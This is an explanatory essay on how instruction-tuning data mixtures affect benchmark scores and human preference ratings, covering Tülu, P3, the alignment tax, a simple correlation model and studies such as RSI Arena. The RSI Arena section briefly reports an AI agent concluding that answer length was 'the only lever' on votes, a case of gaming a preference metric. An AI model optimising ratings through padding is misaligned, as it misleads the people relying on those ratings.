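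Still, mixing removed most of the divergence. The model trained on P3 alone trailed the Alpaca model by about 15 points at 7B and 16 at 13B, and training on both datasets closed more than four fifths of that gap. Mixing also helped with programming. P3 alone had reduced the 13B model's score from 26.2 to 1.8, but with CodeAlpaca also in the mixture, the score was 25.0. CodeAlpaca's 20,000 short exercises are unlikely to have restored an ability that P3 had erased, so P3 seems to have taught the model a way of responding that code examples could override.

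Adding P3 raised the benchmark average only modestly, by 1.0 to 1.7 points for models trained on CodeAlpaca, with or without Alpaca, and not at all for models trained on Alpaca alone. At 13B, the model trained only on Alpaca did as well on these benchmarks as the one trained on P3. Adding templated data to Alpaca at that size lowered the ratings without raising the benchmark average.

The separate skill ratings are ambiguous evidence about the cause. When the researchers added P3 to the other two datasets at 13B, insightfulness and factuality each fell by 5.4 points, completeness by 4.4, and conciseness by 3.6. Answers that are too short would explain the drops in insightfulness and completeness, but brevity alone should not lower conciseness. Either the responses were worse in other ways, or GPT-4's general impression of them affected every rating.

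The added datasets made the mixtures larger, but the extra size probably matters little, because benchmark scores levelled off after about 10,000 examples of each type. Wang, Li and colleagues also reported benchmark scores for different ratios of specialized to general data, but not GPT-4's ratings, which would have shown whether a little templated data lowers those ratings less than a lot does.

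### Pretraining text and the alignment tax

Mixing was also OpenAI's remedy for the alignment tax, the drop in GPT-3's benchmark scores after reinforcement learning on people's preferences. To mix in pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to maximize

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where E stands for an average and π is the model in training. In the first part, x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's response, and r is the score from the model that predicts contractors' preferences. The β term is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, the supervised model at the start of reinforcement learning. In the second part, z is a piece of pretraining text, and γ sets how much the model gains from predicting it well. Without the mixing, γ is 0. With it, they used 27.8.

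The results for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD (F1) | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
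| French to English (BLEU) | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining text recovered 78% of the lost performance on SQuAD, 69% on translation and only 15% on DROP. With examples, it recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD and about three quarters on translation and DROP. Translation was scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation.

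Results on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, show that much of an alignment tax can come from answer format. Supervised training alone cut the score from 27.5 to 15.8. But with a few examples in the prompt, the same supervised model scored slightly higher than GPT-3. It could evidently still do the task, but needed examples to answer in the expected form. Reinforcement learning caused a further loss that examples did not remove.

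Contractors' choices changed little when the researchers added pretraining text, although the larger models did slightly worse with it on prompts written for the original GPT-3. This differs from the effect of P3, perhaps because pretraining text does not consist of requests and replies. It can preserve what a model knows without teaching it a competing way to answer users.

Ouyang and colleagues tried to keep a 1.3-billion-parameter model close to its starting point by raising the penalty coefficient β to 100 times its usual value. The benchmark losses remained, and the predicted preference score fell sharply.

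### Later Tülu recipes

In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues revised the full Tülu mixture five months after the original study. They cut FLAN V2 and CoT to 50,000 examples each, dropped Dolly, and kept only the best-rated Open Assistant conversations. They added LIMA, along with 30,000 examples each from WizardLM, whose instructions a model had made more varied and complex, and Open-Orca, which adds model-written explanations to FLAN data. The new mixture, V2, has about 326,000 examples, down from 490,000 in the original, V1.

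They trained LLaMA-2 on both mixtures, and at 7B also on ShareGPT alone. The averages again cover MMLU, GSM, BBH, TyDiQA and HumanEval:

| Model size | Training data | Average of five | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | ShareGPT alone | 32.5 | 72.3 |
| 7B | V1 mixture | 43.4 | 64.5 |
| 7B | V2 mixture | 43.2 | 73.9 |
| 13B | V1 mixture | 50.7 | 67.7 |
| 13B | V2 mixture | 50.6 | 78.9 |
| 70B | V1 mixture | 66.3 | 82.8 |
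| 70B | V2 mixture | 66.2 | 86.6 |

At 7B, V2 matched ShareGPT's win rate and kept V1's lead of nearly 11 points over ShareGPT on the benchmarks. V2's 1.6-point advantage in win rate amounts to 13 prompts and could be due to chance. Mixing training data therefore does not have to lower the win rate. These win rates are not comparable with those in the original study because the evaluation set-up changed. The 7B V1 model scored 57.3 in the original study and 64.5 in this one.

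Although the averages were stable, some individual scores fell while others rose. At 13B, V2 lowered GSM from 53.0 to 46.0 and TyDiQA from 58.8 to 53.2, but raised HumanEval from 38.9 to 49.0. Ivison and colleagues attribute the GSM loss to the smaller amount of CoT data, which includes GSM's own training problems. Some of the earlier mixture's advantage over ShareGPT in arithmetic may also have come from this CoT data.

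It's unclear which change raised the win rate. The team credits the larger share of model-written data similar to ShareGPT, but it also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The old limit would have cut off about 63,900 of V2's examples, while the new one cut off 20. The V2 models could therefore learn from complete long conversations, and the win rates aren't corrected for response length.

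The team then trained the V2 models further on preference pairs with DPO, and win rates rose by 8.5 to 11.2 points. TyDiQA scores fell by 13.5 points at 13B and 17.8 at 70B, while no other benchmark score changed by more than 3.5 points at any size. A general loss of ability would have affected more benchmarks. At 7B, where TyDiQA scores fell by only 1.9 points, responses to the AlpacaEval prompts became 15% longer.

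Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, first listed the skills they wanted, including factual recall, mathematics, coding, chat and following precise instructions. They collected public data and generated new prompts for these skills, then removed training examples that overlapped with their benchmarks. They also set aside a second group of benchmarks, whose scores they did not look at while choosing the data. They measured chat by the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval 2.0.

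Tülu 3 405B was trained in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning that rewards only answers a program has verified as correct. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 30.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 49.8 after DPO and 51.4 after reinforcement learning. Its average on eight benchmarks, excluding the win rate and safety tests, rose from 82.1 to 82.6 and then to 83.6. DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, but reinforcement learning raised it to 67.3. One model could therefore improve on both benchmarks and a preference measure, though comparing these stages does not show what the supervised mixture contributed.

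### Holding response length fixed

The results suggest that benchmark scores and preference ratings measure largely separate qualities. Models trained on mixed data kept most of the benchmark gains from templated data and most of the chat quality from chat data, and V2 matched the win rate of ShareGPT alone. But the two kinds of data do interfere. In the first Tülu mixtures and in every combination with P3, templated data came with lower scores in GPT-4 evaluations. No study had people compare a model trained only on ShareGPT with one trained on a mixture, so human ratings may not show the same drop.

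The interference could come from short responses or from something else in templated data, such as the narrow range of tasks. Researchers could test this by training three copies of one base model on ShareGPT. The second copy would also train on unmodified FLAN V2, and the third on FLAN V2 with each answer expanded to the typical length of a ShareGPT response. If only the second copy lost chat quality, short responses would be the cause. If the third lost as much, length would not explain the loss.

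Open-Orca resembles the expanded dataset, but Ivison and colleagues added it along with several others, so its separate effect is unknown. Because a strong model wrote its explanations, their quality as well as their length could improve the ratings. The experiment would need to avoid this problem. A fourth copy, trained on the original FLAN V2 answers and on ShareGPT responses cut to a similar length, could help. If it scored well above the second copy on TyDiQA, long responses had been holding the second copy's score down.

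People would then have to compare answers of matched length from the two copies. If they still preferred the ShareGPT-only model, the templated data had made the second copy's answers worse in some way besides length.

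## Why the two scores agree across models of different strength

Several studies since 2023 have found that benchmark scores and human preferences rank models in much the same order. Most of these studies compared finished chat models that differed in size or pretraining. Their findings are compatible with the 2023 comparisons because those kept the base model fixed and changed the tuning data. In the 2023 comparisons, training LLaMA 13B on FLAN V2 or ShareGPT gave nearly equal MMLU scores but win rates 67 points apart.

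A 70B chat model usually answers more exam questions correctly than a 7B one and also writes better replies, because it learned more in pretraining. Two copies of one 13B model, one tuned to answer in single words and the other in paragraphs, have about the same knowledge. Any difference between their scores comes from the tuning, which can easily change a model's benchmark score without changing its preference rating, or the reverse.

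### A simple model of the two scores

Let s be a model's strength, meaning the ability it gained in pretraining, and let f and g be what tuning adds to each score:

benchmark = s + f

preference = s + g

Only s appears in both equations. If s, f and g are independent, the Pearson correlation between the two scores across a set of models is

r = σₛ² ÷ √((σₛ² + σ_f²)(σₛ² + σ_g²))

where each σ is the standard deviation of that quantity across the models. If strength has a standard deviation of 10 and f and g have 5 each, r is 100/125, or 0.8. If all the models share a base, σₛ is 0 and so is r, although tuning affects the scores exactly as before.

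The correlation therefore depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. With the same f and g, the correlation is 0.94 when the standard deviation of strength is 20 and 0.5 when it is 5.

The two scores can have a high correlation across models even when tuning that raises benchmark scores tends to lower preference ratings. If f and g, the effects of tuning on the two scores, have a correlation of −0.5, the scores also have a correlation of −0.5 among models with the same base. Among models whose strength has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is still 0.7.

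### One training mixture on eight base models

In the Tülu study, Wang and colleagues compared datasets by training one base model on twelve of them, and compared base models by training eight on a single dataset, the full Tülu mixture. Two of the eight, OPT and Pythia, are about the size of LLaMA 7B but had much less pretraining.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
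| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 23.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.0 trillion | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA 30B | 1.4 trillion | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 2.0 trillion | 52.3 | 64.0 |

The rank correlation between MMLU and win rate, calculated from these figures, is 0.86, and the correlations for the other four benchmarks are between 0.86 and 0.90. For TyDiQA it is 0.90, compared with −0.92 across the twelve datasets on LLaMA 13B. Both comparisons used the same benchmark, judge and prompts, so the reversal comes from what the researchers varied.

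The two scores can still rank models of similar strength differently. LLaMA 65B scored 1.5 points higher than LLaMA 30B on MMLU, but its win rate was half a point lower, a difference of about four prompts.

The simple model wrongly assumes that extra strength adds the same amount to the win rate whatever the tuning. Going from LLaMA 7B to 13B added 7.9 points with the full mixture but only 0.1 with FLAN V2. Any extra knowledge in the larger model may not show in a three-word answer. The win rate with FLAN V2 was also so close to zero that small improvements might not have registered.

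Tuning data affected win rates much more than model size did. Going from 7B to 65B raised the win rate by 11 to 15 points with ShareGPT, the full mixture or the human-written mixture, while changing the dataset at 13B shifted it by up to 67 points. Across the four LLaMA sizes in the table, the standard deviation is 6.9 for MMLU and 6.4 for the win rate. Across the twelve datasets, it is 5.2 for MMLU and 24.8 for the win rate. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.2 for a set of models that varied this much in both size and tuning data.

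The two scores therefore correlate highly only when the models vary widely in strength and their developers tuned them in broadly similar ways. Most sets of chat models meet the second condition, since few developers would release a chat model trained only on FLAN V2.

### Four sizes of Llama 2 Chat

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared four Llama 2 Chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They chose this family because its models differed little except in size.

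More than 2,000 paid annotators compared each model's responses with those of GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The comparisons included 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 longer conversations, with tasks ranging from answering factual questions to rewording an unfriendly note about parking. The researchers divided the results into 55 human scores per model and measured how each correlated with 160 benchmark scores.

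Most correlations between benchmark scores and human ratings were high, and Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that benchmarks are reasonable stand-ins for human judgments. However, human scores for safety and for two kinds of adversarial prompt fell as most benchmark scores rose. They suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor. Human scores for help with language and for open questions had little relation to most benchmarks.

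With only four models, a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Any two measures that improve with each increase in model size will have a rank correlation of exactly 1, even if they have nothing else in common.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations. They interpret these as a general ability and some subtler factors. But their data came from four models, and four models can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so any such data would have given three dimensions or fewer.

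The team also fitted a linear formula to three of the models and used it to predict the fourth model's human scores from its benchmark scores. The predictions were close, though the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample. The formula was also based only on differences between model sizes. Applied to a Llama 2 model tuned on FLAN V2, it could predict a higher rating from a higher MMLU score, even though the 2023 results suggest the rating would be very low.

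### Correlations with Chatbot Arena

Other studies cover models from many developers and use ratings from Chatbot Arena voters. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on many tasks rise and fall together. The analysis produced eight, which they call skills, such as general language understanding and graduate-level reasoning.

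For the 13 models that also had Arena ratings, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those ratings. A plain average of the benchmark's task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86. One task alone, a version of the question-answering test HotpotQA, reached about 0.97.

The average of the skills may do worse because it weights all eight equally. General language understanding and specialist knowledge correlated strongly with Arena ratings, while numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning correlated weakly. Maimon and colleagues argue that voters reward fluency and confidence over qualities that take effort to check. That would fit the evidence that crowd workers miss errors in assertive responses, but 13 models are too few to rule out other explanations. A model judge, DeepSeek-R1, also graded the 19 tasks that required written output, so some of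 the agreement with voters could reflect tastes the judge shares with them.

Maimon and colleagues also compare two models with nearly identical Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, but very different skill profiles. The choice between them could matter a great deal to a user who needs exact figures from a long contract, and the ratings would not help that user choose.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compares 23 models with their style-controlled Arena ranking from April 2025. This ranking adjusts statistically for the length and formatting of responses.

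| Test | How it scores responses | Rank correlation with the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | a program checks whether the response followed precise instructions | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | a model judge compares responses | 0.91 |
| MixEval | comparison with reference answers | 0.82 |
| AlpacaEval | a model judge compares responses | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | the same, corrected for length | 0.75 |

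IFEval matched the Arena at least as well as any of the tests that use a model judge, although it was designed to check things like formatting. A test can rank models as voters do without measuring preference, if test scores and votes both depend on model strength.

All the correlations were lower than the tests' makers had reported at release. The original figure for length-controlled AlpacaEval was 0.98. Style control explains part of the difference, because the correlation with the Arena ranking without style control was 0.82. Correcting for length no longer improved the match, since raw AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.84 with the same ranking.

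Liu and colleagues suggest that the newer set of models is harder to rank because the models are stronger. Under the simple model, the difficulty comes from how close the models are in strength, not how strong they are, and the published scores allow a rough check. When the comparison is narrowed from the full set to the twelve models that rank highest in the Arena, which are closer together, Arena-Hard's correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.62, MixEval's from 0.82 to 0.51 and length-controlled AlpacaEval's from 0.75 to 0.34. The correlation for the full set therefore overstates how useful these tests are to a developer choosing between two leading models.

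### Ten models from one base

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the 2023 design, because the ten models they compared all started from the same base, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B Base. Ten leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, did the training as agents. Each had six days and 1,000 hours of GPU time to turn the base model into an assistant, and each chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version.

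The researchers ran the results on 20 benchmarks. They also set up a small arena modelled on Chatbot Arena, online and at the COLM 2026 conference. The human ratings rest on 795 votes. To combine benchmarks with different scales, the team measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA's own tuned version:

progress = 100 × (model − base) ÷ (NVIDIA's version − base)

A model's overall progress is the median over the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA's version led the base by more than 10 points.

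Across the ten models, progress and human rating had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 after adjusting the ratings for style. The simple model predicts a correlation of 0 when there is one base and f and g are independent. Unrelated rankings of ten models would rarely have a correlation above about 0.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The separate benchmarks gave very different results. The values for MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench below are calculated from the published scores.

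| Benchmark | Content | Scored by | Correlation with human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | users' requests | model judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | users' requests | model judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | program | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | program | 0.77 |
| BBEH | reasoning | program | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge in many subjects | program | 0.26 |
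| LiveCodeBench | programming | program | 0.22 |
| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | program | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | competition mathematics | program | −0.30 |

Part of the overall 0.73 correlation comes from the choice of benchmarks. Three of the 12 benchmarks in the progress score, including WildBench and Arena-Hard, use a model judge to grade open-ended responses, so they are closer to preference ratings than to tests with an answer key. Without those three, the correlation falls to about 0.5, which could be due to chance.

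MMLU-Pro, the nearest equivalent here to the MMLU test of 2023, also has a weak correlation, at 0.26. The two programming tests give conflicting results, so the strong link between HumanEval and win rate in the Tülu study may not extend to programming in general. The mathematics results also need caution because AIME has 30 problems and three of the ten models solved none of them, which leaves little basis for ranking those models.

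### Why sharing a base did not remove the correlation

SciCode, GPQA and BBEH still have high correlations, and no model judge scored them. The likeliest explanation is that the agents differed in how well they trained their models. If c is the quality of the training, the equations become

benchmark = s + c + f

preference = s + c + g

and the scores can agree even when s is the same for every model. With f and g at a standard deviation of 5, c would need one of about 8 to produce a correlation of 0.73. In the Tülu study, one team trained every model with the same code, so c varied less, although poor data could still lower both scores.

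A fault that lowered both scores of the model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 gives some support to this explanation. The base model had never learned to produce the marker that ends a response, so every agent had to teach its model to stop. Muse Spark 1.3's model often reasoned until it ran out of space. On GPQA, it left 1,335 of 1,584 answers without the required final line. In the arena, the researchers' software had to force a final answer in 8.6% of its responses.

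That model also shows the opposite pattern. Its agent trained it on long written solutions to math problems, and it scored 66.7 on AIME, compared with 21.7 for NVIDIA's version with reasoning mode off. People ranked it eighth of the ten after adjustment for style. Long reasoning helped it solve hard problems, but it often gave visitors a short or forced answer to an ordinary question.

The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked last with voters, and its answers resembled those of the templated models of 2023. Half of its answers were under 473 characters, and about a fifth were under 150. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the arena. Huang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks mostly test one skill in a fixed format, while people judge whole answers to their own questions.

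Unlike in the 2023 comparisons, the agents varied the training method and the amount of computing as well as the data, and six of them also trained on preference pairs. Many used the same public data, especially the Tülu 3 collection. None of the ten models was trained on templated data alone, so the experiment cannot show whether FLAN V2 would still produce such low ratings on a 2026 base model.

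### Training on people's votes

In a second stage, Huang and colleagues gave each agent three more days and the 213 to 276 comparisons that included its model, with people's votes. They tested the new models on the same benchmarks and in a new arena, using NVIDIA's version as a fixed reference in both arenas.

Eight of the ten models gained relative to NVIDIA's version in the style-adjusted ratings, and the median gain was 28 points. Benchmark progress hardly changed, with a median gain of 2 points. The correlation between progress and the style-adjusted rating fell from 0.72 to 0.30. One reason may be that the range of those ratings had shrunk from 208 points to 132.

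Each model's change between stages is more informative because comparing a model with its own earlier version removes whatever the two versions have in common. Changes in benchmark progress and changes in human rating had a correlation of −0.19. With ten models, this is consistent with no relation, as the original model predicts, but also with a moderate relation in either direction.

| Model trained by | Change in rating gap | Change in benchmark progress | Median answer, in tokens |
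|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 to 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 to 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | 342 to 460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 to 305 |

The DeepSeek-trained model's answers became eight times as long, and its rating rose the most. But the Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length, so the agents had also found other ways to please voters. According to the records, agents worked on incomplete answers, repetition and unnecessary refusals. One agent nevertheless concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes.

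The MiniMax-trained model's preference score rose while its GPQA score fell from 48.3 to 4.7, but the GPQA drop came mostly from a change in answer format, as did several benchmark losses in 2023. After training, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program reads, compared with 80 before. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.2 to 61.0. Its safety did get worse on one measure, StrongREJECT, where its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. MiniMax's agent trained the model on the model's own answers to public prompts rather than on the votes, so the votes did not directly cause these changes.

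### Choosing the version that people prefer

A developer can also raise a preference rating without improving any model, by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies do this with many privately tested versions, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

Suppose a company tunes ten versions of one base model. They are equally strong, but their ratings differ because of style and because each rating rests on a limited number of votes. If the ratings are normally distributed, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the company picks that version, then in the simple model it has selected for a high g and for luck, and there is no reason to expect a higher benchmark score.

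*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated testing ten versions of a model and found that this raised the highest score by about 100 points. If two models were equally good, a lead that large would wrongly imply that one wins about 64% of their comparisons. The researchers then submitted several versions to the real Arena and again found an advantage, even when the models were identical or nearly so. When the models are identical, the advantage can come only from luck in the votes.

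This kind of selection weakens the link between Arena ratings and benchmarks for reasons unrelated to templated or chat data. It also helps some companies more than others, because the gain depends on how many versions each can test. Huang and colleagues' ratings avoid this bias because each agent could enter only one final model in each arena.
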